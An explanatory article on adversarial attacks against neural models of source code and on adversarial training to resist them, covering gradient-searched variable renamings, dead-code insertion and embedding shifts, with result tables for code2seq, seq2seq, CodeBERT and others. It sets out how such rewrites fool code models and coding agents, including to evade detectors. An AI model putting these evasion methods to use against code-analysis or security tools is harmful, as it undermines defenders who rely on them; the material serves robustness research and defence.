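# Adversarial training and provable robustness for models of source code

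## What does it mean for a model of code to be robust?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it or writes more code. Programmers use such models to complete functions, look for bugs and navigate large code bases. Renaming a variable or adding a statement that does nothing may change the model's answer, even though the program behaves exactly as before. A model is robust to a given set of such changes if its answer stays correct under every one of them. In adversarial training, researchers try to achieve this by training the model on the most damaging changes that a search can find. In work on provable robustness, they look for a proof that no change in the set can alter the answer.

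Researchers first found brittleness in small networks, but it persists in larger models. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested how well coding agents (language models that read files and run tools on their own) analysed programs for vulnerabilities before and after the programs were rewritten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the Claude Code tool, succeeded on 26% of the original cases. After rewriting, its success rate ranged from 7% to 30% depending on the transformation, so one of the changes helped.

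### What code models do, and what they take in

Much of the early research used method naming, in which the model predicts a method's name from its body. The task is convenient because methods in public code already have names, which serve as the correct answers. In type inference, the model predicts whether an expression is a number, a string or something else in a language such as JavaScript, where programmers need not declare types. In defect detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a bug or a security vulnerability, and in clone detection, it predicts whether two programs do the same job. Code generation covers completion, translation between programming languages and repair.

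The evidence covers these tasks unevenly. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) reviews 45 studies that rewrite programs and check whether the model's output stays the same. Encoder-only models such as CodeBERT, which classify code rather than write it, appear in 62.2% of the studies, while decoder-only models such as GPT appear in 26.7%. Java is used in 33 of the studies and JavaScript in five.

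Models of code take programs as input in several forms. CodeBERT takes a sequence of tokens, the words and symbols that make up the program text. Other models take the syntax tree, in which the inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and conditionals and the leaves hold names and constants. code2vec, a method-naming model that appears throughout this literature, breaks the tree into paths between leaves. Graph models add edges to the tree. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, for instance, link each use of a variable to another use of the same variable, and the network passes information along the edges.

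The form in which a model reads code matters because the same rewrite changes each form differently. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* that renaming a variable changes only leaves of the syntax tree. Swapping two independent statements reorders two subtrees, adding an unused declaration adds a few nodes, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop removes and inserts more nodes. They applied these rewrites to Java methods that the models had named correctly. Depending on the rewrite and the dataset, the prediction changed in 10% to 43% of cases for code2vec and in 2% to 9% for GGNN, a graph network.

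Graph-based models are not always robust either. On methods that GGNN had named wrongly to begin with, its answer changed in 31% to 62% of cases. Clone detectors are also sensitive to how a program writes its constants. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), rewriting constants on one benchmark lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 24.7 points for the token-based CodeBERT, 19.9 for the tree-based ASTNN and 14.1 for the graph-based GraphCodeBERT.

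### Rewrites that keep the behaviour

A semantics-preserving rewrite changes the text of a program and leaves its behaviour the same. Here is a short Java method, followed by the same method with a parameter renamed, with a dead statement added, and with its loop rewritten:

```java
// Original
int countPositive(int[] values) {
    int n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
        if (values[i] > 0) n++;
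    }
    return n;
}

// Renaming: values becomes prices
int countPositive(int[] prices) {
    int n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        if (prices[i] > 0) n++;
    }
    return n;
}

// Dead statement: nothing ever uses "header"
int countPositive(int[] values) {
    int header = 0;
    int n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
        if (values[i] > 0) n++;
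    }
    return n;
}

// Loop rewrite: for becomes while
int countPositive(int[] values) {
    int n = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < values.length) {
        if (values[i] > 0) n++;
        i++;
    }
    return n;
}
```

All four return the same number for every array. Renaming is the most common change, used in 86.5% of the studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed, compared with 64.5% for dead code and 58% for changes to control flow. Renaming and dead code also give an attacker the most freedom. The new name can be almost any word, including one typical of programs with a different correct answer.

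Rewriting code without changing its behaviour is harder than it looks. The loop rewrite above is safe, but the same recipe breaks a `for` loop whose body contains a `continue` statement, because the jump then skips `i++`. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 published transformations from four code repositories and applied them to C and C++ functions. They checked up to 20 results of each transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the program did. When a rewrite alters behaviour, the old label may no longer be right, so a changed prediction may not be an error.

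Some rewrites are borderline because they slightly change a program's behavior. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, wrap code in a try-catch block and acknowledge that this changes how the program handles errors, though normal runs stay the same. Other researchers insert print statements, which add a line of output.

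For some tasks, a change may alter a program's behaviour as long as the correct answer stays the same. Bielik and Vechev call such changes label-preserving. Their models infer types, so the allowed changes include adding a parameter to a function and replacing the number 2 with 7, the string `"get"` with `"load"`, or `true` with `false`. These replacements change what the program does but not the types of the values. Such changes would not be a fair test of a defect detector, since changing a constant can create or remove a bug. Conversely, adding a dead declaration preserves behaviour but changes the correct answer for a model that flags unused variables. Testers therefore have to choose the allowed changes to suit the task.

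### How a renamed array turned "sort" into "contains"

The best-known demonstration comes from Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. They gave code2vec a Java method that sorts an array, and the model correctly predicted the name `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction became `contains`, at 99.97%. When they instead added an unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits`, the prediction became `escape`, at 100%.

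They did not find these words by luck. Ordinary training computes how the model's error changes with its weights, and adjusts the weights. The attack holds the weights fixed and asks how the error changes with the input. It represents the variable name as a vector $\bar v$ with one entry for each word in the model's vocabulary, and takes a step

$$v' = \bar v - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar v} J(\theta, c, y_{\text{bad}})$$

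where $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the fixed weights, $c$ the program, $y_{\text{bad}}$ the wrong answer the attacker wants and $\eta$ the step size. The word with the largest entry in $v'$ becomes the new name. The attacker then runs the model on the renamed program and repeats the step if the answer has not yet changed. When any wrong answer will do, the attacker steps in the opposite direction, away from the correct label.

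Yefet and colleagues ran this second version on methods that code2vec had named correctly, renaming one variable in each. Code2vec still named 6% of them correctly. When they added a declaration instead, it named about 22% correctly, probably because a variable appears in many places and the added declaration in only one. GGNN did better under renaming, with 58% still correct, but on a different task with at most five possible answers.

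### Average case and worst case

Yefet and colleagues also tested the same model with random names, using the same number of tries per program. The model's answer stayed correct for 34.1% of the methods, compared with 6% when the names were not chosen at random.

The gap reflects two different questions. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the set of programs that the allowed rewrites can make out of program $x$, including $x$ itself, and $y$ for the correct answer. Average robustness is the probability that the model $f$ is right on a randomly drawn member of the set:

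$$\Pr_{x' \sim \Delta(x)}\,[\,f(x') = y\,]$$

Worst-case robustness requires $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $\Delta(x)$. If a model fails on one allowed name in a thousand for a program, its average accuracy over those names is 99.9%, but its worst-case score for that program is zero.

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) compares random and adversarial program changes on code2seq, a successor of code2vec that scored 41.4 F1 on the unmodified test programs. Renaming a parameter to a random word lowered F1 by 0.3 points, while renaming it to a word chosen by gradient search lowered it by 4.7. Inserting a print statement lowered F1 by 3.8 points with a random word and by 10.2 with one chosen by the search. Unrolling a `while` loop involves no choice of word, and F1 fell by 0.4 points in both cases.

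Whether a model's average or worst-case performance matters more depends on who changes the code. A colleague tidying up variable names isn't trying to fool the model, so its average performance across rewrites shows roughly what to expect. A malware author trying to evade a detector will keep changing names until one works, so the worst case matters. Adversarial training addresses the worst case by minimising the model's loss on the worst rewrite that a search can find.

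The worst case also depends on which rewrites the attacker may use. A name like `ttypes` would puzzle a human reader, so *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) requires adversarial examples to use reasonable names and follow coding conventions, as well as preserve syntax and behaviour. Allowing fewer rewrites raises the model's score by making attacks harder, so a robustness score means little unless the reader knows which rewrites were allowed.

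### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Finding the worst case with certainty would require testing every allowed rewrite. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that for a function with $n$ arguments, the number of possible renamings is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and three arguments, renaming alone produces about 125 billion programs, and inserting dead statements adds more.

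So researchers run an adversary, a procedure that searches the allowed rewrites of a program for one that makes the model fail. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that program, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the rewritten code. If it finds none, the model may still not be robust, because a stronger attack might find a rewrite that the weaker one missed, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for image classifiers, and it also holds for models of code.

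The code2vec figures show how loose the upper bound can be. Testing only random names would put the share of correct answers that survive renaming at 34.1%, when the true share was at most 6%. Even 6% is probably too high, because Yefet and colleagues followed only the two most promising names at each step, for two steps, and they say a longer search would succeed more often. Bielik and Vechev tried 1,300 modifications on every sample to come close to the true figure, but their figure is also an upper bound. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no rewrite in the set can change the answer.

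### Ten programs, several percentages

Suppose a test set has ten programs, and the model is right on eight of them in their original form. An adversary then tries 20 rewrites of each of those eight. For five of the programs, the model is right on every rewrite. For each of the other three, it is wrong on four of the 20.

| Figure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8 of 10 programs | 80% |
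| Robust accuracy | 5 of 10 programs | 50% |
| Attack success rate, among programs the model first got right | 3 of 8 programs | 37.5% |
| Attack success rate, among all programs | 3 of 10 programs | 30% |
| Failures among rewritten copies | 12 of 160 copies | 7.5% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified programs the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every rewrite tried. The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs on which the adversary makes the model wrong. Its most sensible denominator is the eight programs the model got right at the start, because the model was already wrong on the other two. However, papers differ in what they count. Robustness as Yefet and colleagues define it would be 5 in 8 here, or 62.5%. Rabin and colleagues count rewritten copies, including those of programs the model got wrong from the start, so a change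 from one wrong name to another also raises their figure.

Attack success rates can mislead even when they are always calculated over the programs the model gets right before the attack. Suppose a defence lowers the model's clean score from eight programs out of ten to six, while the same five survive every rewrite. The attack success rate drops from 3 in 8 to 1 in 6, which looks like a large gain in robustness, but robust accuracy stays at 50% and the model has become worse at ordinary code.

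A small change in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on writing assertions, which are checkable statements about how a circuit should behave. Renaming identifiers in the circuit description made 21 of the model's roughly 206 correct answers wrong (10.2%), but it also made 18 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

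## How does training against the worst-case rewrite work?

In adversarial training, a model learns from the most damaging rewrites that a search can find. The method comes from image classification, and in 2020 Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted it to code models that predict method names.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the loss small on average. The loss $L(w, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with weights $w$ does on program $x$ when the correct answer is $y$. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

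$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q \in Q^k} L(w, q(x), y)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a sequence of $k$ semantics-preserving rewrites, $Q^k$ is the set of all such sequences, and $q(x)$ is the program produced by applying $q$ to $x$. The inner maximum is an attack that holds the weights fixed and finds the sequence with the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which changes the weights to make that highest loss small.

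Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow only sequences of exactly $k$ rewrites, which leaves out shorter sequences and the original program. A model trained on this formula alone might therefore never see ordinary code, which is what most users will give it. In practice, they train on a weighted mix of the loss on the original program and the loss on the rewritten one, with a mixing weight of 0.4.

The formula adapts one that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their adversary may change every pixel by a small amount. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back whenever a step leaves the allowed range. This search could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum, so they tested it by restarting from 100,000 random points around each of several images.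 The final losses were close together, and they concluded that gradient methods solve the inner problem well enough for training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR10.

This evidence doesn't apply to code, because a variable name can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The search has to jump from word to word, but the gradient only predicts the effect of small changes. The search can therefore miss the worst-case rewrite, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the model is robust.

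### Sketches with holes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call their attacker a $k$-adversary because it applies $k$ rewrites in a row. An attack requires choosing which rewrites to use and which words to put into them. To separate these choices, they use sketches, an idea from program synthesis. A sketch is a program with holes in it. For example, a model might have to predict the name of a three-line Java method, where the right answer is `isEven`.

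```java
boolean ?(int number) {
    return number % 2 == 0;
}
```

Renaming the parameter and adding a print statement gives a sketch with two holes:

```java
boolean ?(int HOLE_A) {
    System.out.println("HOLE_B");
    return HOLE_A % 2 == 0;
}
```

Both occurrences of `HOLE_A` must receive the same word, and `HOLE_B` must receive a different one. The number of sketches grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Eight kinds of rewrite make 32,768 five-rewrite sequences.

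No efficient method is likely to find the worst sequence every time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that this inner problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size and no limit on time. A fast exact algorithm would make all of those problems quick to solve, and complexity theorists strongly doubt that this is possible.

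Long sequences of rewrites make the worst case hard to find, because one rewrite can create the code that the next one changes. For instance, adding a dead declaration introduces a variable that a later rewrite can rename. With one rewrite and one hole, an adversary could in theory try every word, but even that is too slow for training. At 5,000 words per hole, one pass over 150,000 programs would take 750 million runs of the model for each kind of rewrite.

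The adversary therefore approximates the worst-case rewrite. It fills the holes in each sketch with a single gradient step and keeps the filled program with the highest loss. Yefet and colleagues use the same gradient step for attacks that aim for any wrong prediction, but they apply it to a variable name instead of a hole.

One such computation takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step and scores the whole vocabulary at once. But the scores are estimates, and this adversary takes the top word after one step, whereas Yefet and colleagues also tried the runners-up. It also chooses the place of each rewrite at random, whether it renames a variable or adds a dead statement at the start or end of the method. Later attacks search for the most damaging place and word together.

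### One training step by hand

Suppose the only allowed rewrite is to rename the parameter of the three-line method, and only three names are available. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to `isEven`. The numbers are made up.

| Name in the hole | Probability of `isEven` | Loss | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `number` | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| `index` | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
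| `password` | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.5 |

The adversary computes the gradient scores and puts the highest-scoring name, `password`, into the hole. The model's loss on the renamed method is 2.30. The rest of the step is the same as in ordinary training. The training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This might raise the probability of `isEven` from 0.10 to 0.16, which would lower the loss to 1.83. Mądry and colleagues train image classifiers the same way, treating the worst image they find as a normal training example.

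Ordinary training would have used the original name, `number`, for which the loss is already 0.22, so the model has little left to learn from it. Data augmentation would have picked a name without using the model. If it picked one of the three at random, with equal probability, the average loss would be 1.04, and it would miss `password` two times out of three.

If the gradient scores had wrongly ranked `index` highest, the model would have trained on a loss of 0.60. It would then have looked fairly robust in the training log, even though `password` could still fool it.

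Even if the adversary finds the worst name, training can change which name is worst. After enough training steps with `password`, the loss with that name may fall below the loss with `index`, which then becomes the worst name. The adversary therefore has to search again each time training returns to the program.

### Keeping program analysis out of the loop

Rewriting a program takes more computation than swapping one word for another. The rewrites work on syntax trees, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues carried them out with separate analysis libraries for Java and Python. The models take either sequences of words or paths through the tree as input. To run the full adversary during training, they would have had to rewrite every program's tree in every pass and convert the result back into the model's input format. Henkel, one of the paper's two lead authors, calls this approach "wildly inefficient"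 in *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts* (2022).

Sketches avoid this problem. Because a sketch leaves holes for the words, the researchers could generate all the sketches once, before training. During training, the adversary only chooses among the stored sketches and fills their holes, so no analysis tool has to run.

This method works best for short sequences of rewrites. With one rewrite per program, 150,000 training programs need at most 1.2 million sketches. With five, the full list would contain about 4.9 billion. The robust models were therefore trained against single rewrites, and sequences of five were used only for testing.

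Training still takes a lot of computation. If the adversary fills eight sketches by gradient and compares their losses, it does several times the computation of an ordinary training step before updating the weights. Henkel reports that the whole project, with more than 32 models and over 160 evaluations, took many hundreds of hours of GPU time.

### Eight rewrites and two small models

The experiments used two networks, seq2seq and code2seq. Seq2seq, the simpler one, reads a method as a sequence of word pieces, and code2seq is the path-based successor of code2vec. Both are small by present standards, so their scores show how the method behaved on the models of 2020 but are a poor guide to current large language models. Henkel lists large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as future work.

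Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained both networks on four datasets, two of Java (java-small and CodeSearchNet Java) and two of Python (CodeSearchNet Python and py150). They cut each dataset to 150,000 methods for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They scored the networks by F1, which gives partial credit for a predicted method name that contains some of the right words.

The next table shows how many F1 points normally trained models lost on java-small under each of the eight rewrites. "Random" means the adversary filled the hole with random words, and "gradient" means it used the gradient step.

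| Rewrite | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dead declaration | 4.0 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
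| Unroll a `while` loop by one step (no hole) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The three rewrites that insert new text did the most damage to seq2seq. In Henkel's example for code2seq, the model correctly named a method `indexOfTarget`, but predicted `search` after someone added two log messages, "Begin search" and "Found". The mistake is understandable because such messages often describe what a method is for.

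Two of Henkel's examples don't quite preserve behaviour. In the unrolled loop, the inner loop redeclares a variable from the enclosing block, which a Java compiler would reject. The try-catch example has an empty catch block, which would silently discard errors. This probably matters little for method naming, because the original name still describes what the method is meant to do.

The accounts differ on how the adversary picks a rewrite. In the 2020 paper, the adversary tries the possible rewrites and keeps the worst, while Henkel describes a random choice followed by a gradient step. For single rewrites, the scores fit the first description. On java-small, code2seq scored 41.4 on unmodified programs and 24.6 when the adversary could choose among all eight rewrites, a drop of 16.8 points. The worst single rewrite lowered the score by 10.2 points, and the average drop over all eight was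 3.9. A random choice could hardly have caused a drop of 16.8, so the adversary must have picked different rewrites for different programs according to how much damage they did. For sequences of five rewrites, which have 32,768 possibilities, random choice is more plausible.

### What the training bought

On CodeSearchNet Java, Ramakrishnan and colleagues obtained these scores for seq2seq. The attack is a single rewrite with its hole filled by gradient.

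| Training of seq2seq | Clean F1 | F1 under attack | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.3 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| Data augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial, holes filled at random | 38.1 | 30.1 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial, holes filled by gradient | 37.8 | 32.8 | 5.0 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the score under attack. It also raised the clean score by 5.5 points, even though training heavily on odd names could have made the model worse at ordinary code. The most likely reason is that 150,000 methods is a small training set for this task, and the rewritten versions act as extra data. If so, a model already trained on far more code would gain less.

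Most of the improvement didn't need the gradient. Filling the holes with random words gave 12.9 of the 15.6 points that seq2seq gained under attack, and the clean score was slightly higher. Across all four datasets and both models, the gradient added between 1.3 and 4.5 points to what random filling achieved. This comparison favours the gradient version, which was trained against the same gradient-based attack used in the test.

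Data augmentation did much worse than either. The researchers drew the augmented copies once, before training, without regard to the model, so part of the deficit may come from repeating the same copies in every pass rather than from the copies being too easy. Training on new random rewrites in each pass, without selecting them by loss, would have separated the two effects.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues published the final version of the paper at a software engineering conference in 2022, with Henkel as first author. In the abstract, they report that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation. Henkel's dissertation from the same year repeats the 2020 paper's scores under attack unchanged, and they include one exception. For seq2seq on java-small, augmentation scored 27.8 under attack, while adversarial training with random filling scored 27.5. The claim holds for the gradient version,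 which scored highest in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

Method naming may also be a task that suits adversarial training. For type inference, Bielik and Vechev gained little from adversarial training until they combined it with other changes to the model.

### The model built for code gained less

Code2seq, which takes the structure of programs into account, did better under attack than seq2seq on all four datasets before robust training, but worse on all four afterwards.

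| F1 under attack | seq2seq, normal | seq2seq, adversarial | code2seq, normal | code2seq, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| java-small | 23.3 | 32.0 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 17.2 | 32.8 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 16.2 | 32.2 | 21.0 | 23.8 |
| py150 | 22.0 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 29.5 |

On the CodeSearchNet Python data, seq2seq gained 16 points and code2seq gained just under three. Augmentation did little for code2seq, with changes between −1.2 and +0.7 points.

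Henkel writes that he had expected code2seq to outperform seq2seq on every task, and he leaves the result for further study. A higher starting point can't fully explain the reversal, because seq2seq started lower and then overtook code2seq. The form of the input may play a part, though these experiments didn't test this. Code2seq receives a method as a sample of paths between leaves, and a name that occurs at several leaves lies at the end of many paths. One renaming can thus change a large part of the model's input, and the changed part may vary with the sample.

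Whatever the cause, a developer who compared the two architectures by attacking the normally trained models would have picked the one that was less robust after adversarial training.

### Training on one rewrite, testing on five

An attacker can apply several rewrites in a row, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked the models with sequences of five, again using gradients to fill the holes. A normally trained seq2seq model fell to 9.8 F1, while one trained only against single rewrites still scored 29.7.

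On average over the four datasets, the five-step attack lowered the scores of normally trained seq2seq models by 21.3 points and those of adversarially trained ones by 9.4. For code2seq, the drops were 24.1 and 16.7 points. Henkel describes the robust models as retaining 56% and 31% more of their original performance, but those percentages are how much smaller the drops became (9.4 is 56% less than 21.3, and 16.7 is 31% less than 24.1).

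This reduces the compute needed for training, since the number of sketches grows rapidly with the length of the sequence. The reason may be that a model that has learned to ignore one irrelevant print statement or odd name can often ignore several. However, the longer attack uses the same eight rewrites and the same way of choosing words, so it only tests the model on more of the kinds of changes it saw in training. Code2seq also still loses 16.7 points, which leaves it very vulnerable.

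### Unfamiliar code and other languages

If adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on incidental words, it might also help on code from a different source, where programmers have other habits. Henkel tested this by training on one dataset and evaluating on the other in the same language, with no attack. The adversarially trained model did better in seven of eight comparisons, by between less than one point and 12 points. The largest gain was for seq2seq trained on py150 and tested on CodeSearchNet Python, which went from 20.0 to 31.9. In the eighth, code2seq lost a tenth of a point.

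The test compared only normal and adversarial training, so it can't show whether the search for bad rewrites made the difference or whether plain augmentation would have done as well.

Adversarial training had mixed effects when models were tested on a language they weren't trained on. Only seq2seq could be tested this way, because code2seq can't read a new language. Models trained on Python gained about four points on average when naming Java methods, while models trained on Java lost about three when naming Python methods. Henkel interprets this as a difference between the two directions, but the loss comes entirely from one training set. Models trained on java-small gained 2.9 and 0.8 points on the two Python test sets. Models trained on CodeSearchNet Java lost 5.8 and 9.3, although adversarial training had nearly doubled seq2seq's score under attack on that dataset.

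## How good must the search for the worst case be?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues pick the location of each rewrite at random and choose the word with one gradient step. A better search would find more damaging rewrites but add computation to every training step. Later researchers have tried both strengthening the search and replacing it with a method that needs less computation.

### Choosing the place as well as the word

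*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) jointly optimises where to change a program and which word to use there. For example, in a function with two lines, `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`, an attacker can rename `b`, rename `r`, or insert a print statement in any of three places.

To search over places and words together, they write the program as a sequence of tokens $P_1, \dots, P_n$. Each token is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the position of one vocabulary word and 0 everywhere else. A binary vector $z$ marks the tokens to change, and one-hot vectors $u_i$ give the new words. The rewritten program is

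$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z \cdot u$$

The attacker replaces the old token with $u_i$ where $z_i$ is 1 and keeps the old token where $z_i$ is 0. All occurrences of a variable change together, and the attacker may change at most $k$ places.

Gradient methods need small steps, which 0s and 1s don't allow. Srikant and colleagues therefore let the entries take any value in between. For example, $z$ might be 0.7 for `b` and 0.3 for `r`, while $u$ is split between `world` and `set`. No real program looks like this, but the network can still compute a loss for the blend. The attacker then searches with projected gradient descent, the step-and-move-back method that Mądry and colleagues used on images. At the end, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and draws a real program from them.

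Updating $z$ and $u$ together can get stuck at a poor solution, so they also tried alternating optimization, which updates $z$ with $u$ fixed and then $u$ with $z$ fixed. The loss changes abruptly between nearby values, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so they smoothed the loss by averaging it over ten slightly shifted copies of $u$. They called this randomized smoothing, a name also used for a voting method that certifies robustness.

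They attacked a seq2seq model on 2,800 Python functions that it had named correctly. Their attack success rate is the share of words in the predicted names that become wrong. With one place changed in each function, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack reached 19.9%. Alternating optimization raised this to 23.2%, and smoothing to 30.3%. Putting random words in random places had no effect.

In one example, the model correctly predicted the method name `call`, and still did after the older attack renamed a loop variable from `key` to `save`. When the attacker optimised where to make the change, it chose a parameter, `a`, but renaming it `copies` didn't fool the model either. With smoothing, the search found the name `datetime`, which changed the prediction to `create`.

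### Training on the stronger attack

Srikant and colleagues then trained seq2seq models against the older attack and against their own. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker changes one place in the program.

| Training | Older attack | Alternating | Alternating with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.9% | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| Against the older attack | 18.0% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
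| Against alternating with smoothing | 12.7% | 13.0% | 13.8% |

Training on the stronger attack produced the more robust model, but training on the older one gave about two-thirds of the benefit. When both models were tested against the strongest attack, the first kind of training lowered the attack's success rate by 16.5 points and the second by 11.1. When tested against the older attack, however, the gain from training on that attack was only 1.9 points, so a researcher who had only the older attack would have badly underestimated the value of training on it.

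After either kind of adversarial training, the three attacks succeed about equally often. This may be because the trained models no longer have a few especially weak places for a better search to find. Training may also have made the gradients less informative, which would weaken all three attacks because they rely on gradients.

Srikant and colleagues do not report the adversarially trained models' F1 on unmodified code, so some of the drop in attack success could have come with a loss of accuracy on that code.

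### Shifting embeddings instead of replacing words

A language model first turns each piece of a word into a vector, called an embedding. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, shift these vectors directly instead of looking for new words. Their method, SPACE, solves the inner problem

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\phi(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

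where $\phi(x)$ holds the embeddings of program $x$, $\delta$ is the shift and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient steps work much as they do on the pixels of an image.

SPACE shifts only the embeddings of identifiers, and it shifts every occurrence of an identifier in the same way. Shifting every token would also alter keywords such as `return` and could give two occurrences of one variable different embeddings.

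Each training step starts with no shift. A backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the shift. The algorithm saves the weight gradient and uses the shift gradient to make the shift more damaging. It does this three times, then updates the weights with the average of the saved gradients. Because the first pass has no shift, a third of the training signal comes from the original program.

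Li, Wu and Zhao tested SPACE on defect detection in C functions from projects such as the Linux kernel. They attacked the models with ALERT, which replaces identifiers with natural-looking names and searches for the most damaging combination.

| Training | CodeBERT, clean accuracy | GraphCodeBERT, clean accuracy | GraphCodeBERT, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.1% | 64.1% | 77.0% |
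| Data augmentation | 63.3% | 63.5% | 75.9% |
| Gradient shifts of all tokens | 64.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Random shifts of identifiers | 64.6% | 65.1% | 69.5% |
| SPACE | 66.0% | 66.1% | 65.9% |

Random shifts of identifiers reduced attack success about two-thirds as much as SPACE did. They also beat gradient shifts of all tokens, so restricting the shifts to identifiers mattered more than searching for the worst ones.

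GraphCodeBERT remained easy to fool. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a robust accuracy of about 15% before SPACE and 23% after. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

### Points that match no program

Only certain points in embedding space correspond to words. A shifted embedding usually lies between these points, so no programmer could type a name that produces it. Li, Wu and Zhao call these inputs "virtual" adversarial examples, and SPACE trains the model on them directly. Srikant and colleagues' search also passes through blends that match no program, but it ends by sampling a real program.

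A real renaming could still fool a model that handles every allowed embedding shift correctly, because those shifts leave out most names that an attacker can use. They also include points that an attacker can't reach. In the published settings for defect detection, each gradient step moves an identifier's embedding by 0.0005, and the total shift never exceeds 0.001. Replacing `array` with `ttypes` almost certainly moves the embedding much further. The shift also can't add a dead statement or change the number of tokens in a name.

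SPACE nevertheless helped against real rewrites, including those by ALERT, which uses real names. Li, Wu and Zhao also tested code search, in which a model finds the function that matches an English description. A fixed set of renamings and other rewrites lowered CodeBERT's search score by 5.5 points with normal training and by 1.9 with SPACE. The most likely explanation is regularisation, which discourages a model from relying on accidental details of its training data. A model that reacts less to small shifts in an identifier probably also relies less on the exact name.

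### Moving the search into pre-training

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) starts the search before the model learns its task. It builds on ContraCode, which uses contrastive learning to train the network, without labels, to give similar vectors to two versions of the same program and different vectors to different programs. ContraCode makes the second version with random rewrites. *CLAWSAT* adds a third version, which an adversary rewrites to push its vector as far as possible from the original's.

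They first froze the pre-trained network and trained only the part that produces the answer. On Python code summarization, the adversarial version raised F1 under attack from 15.5 to 19.1 and left clean F1 unchanged. When they trained all the weights for the task, the advantage shrank from 3.6 points to 1.0 after ordinary training and 0.3 after adversarial training.

They therefore changed the training schedule too. Standard adversarial training attacks each batch of programs as it comes up. Their staggered version first trains on all the original programs, then goes through them again, attacking each batch and training on the result.

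| Pre-training | Training for the task | Clean F1 | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| None | Adversarial, every batch | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| ContraCode | Ordinary | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| With adversarial versions | Adversarial, every batch | 33.0 | 32.7 |
| With adversarial versions | Staggered | 42.1 | 40.7 |

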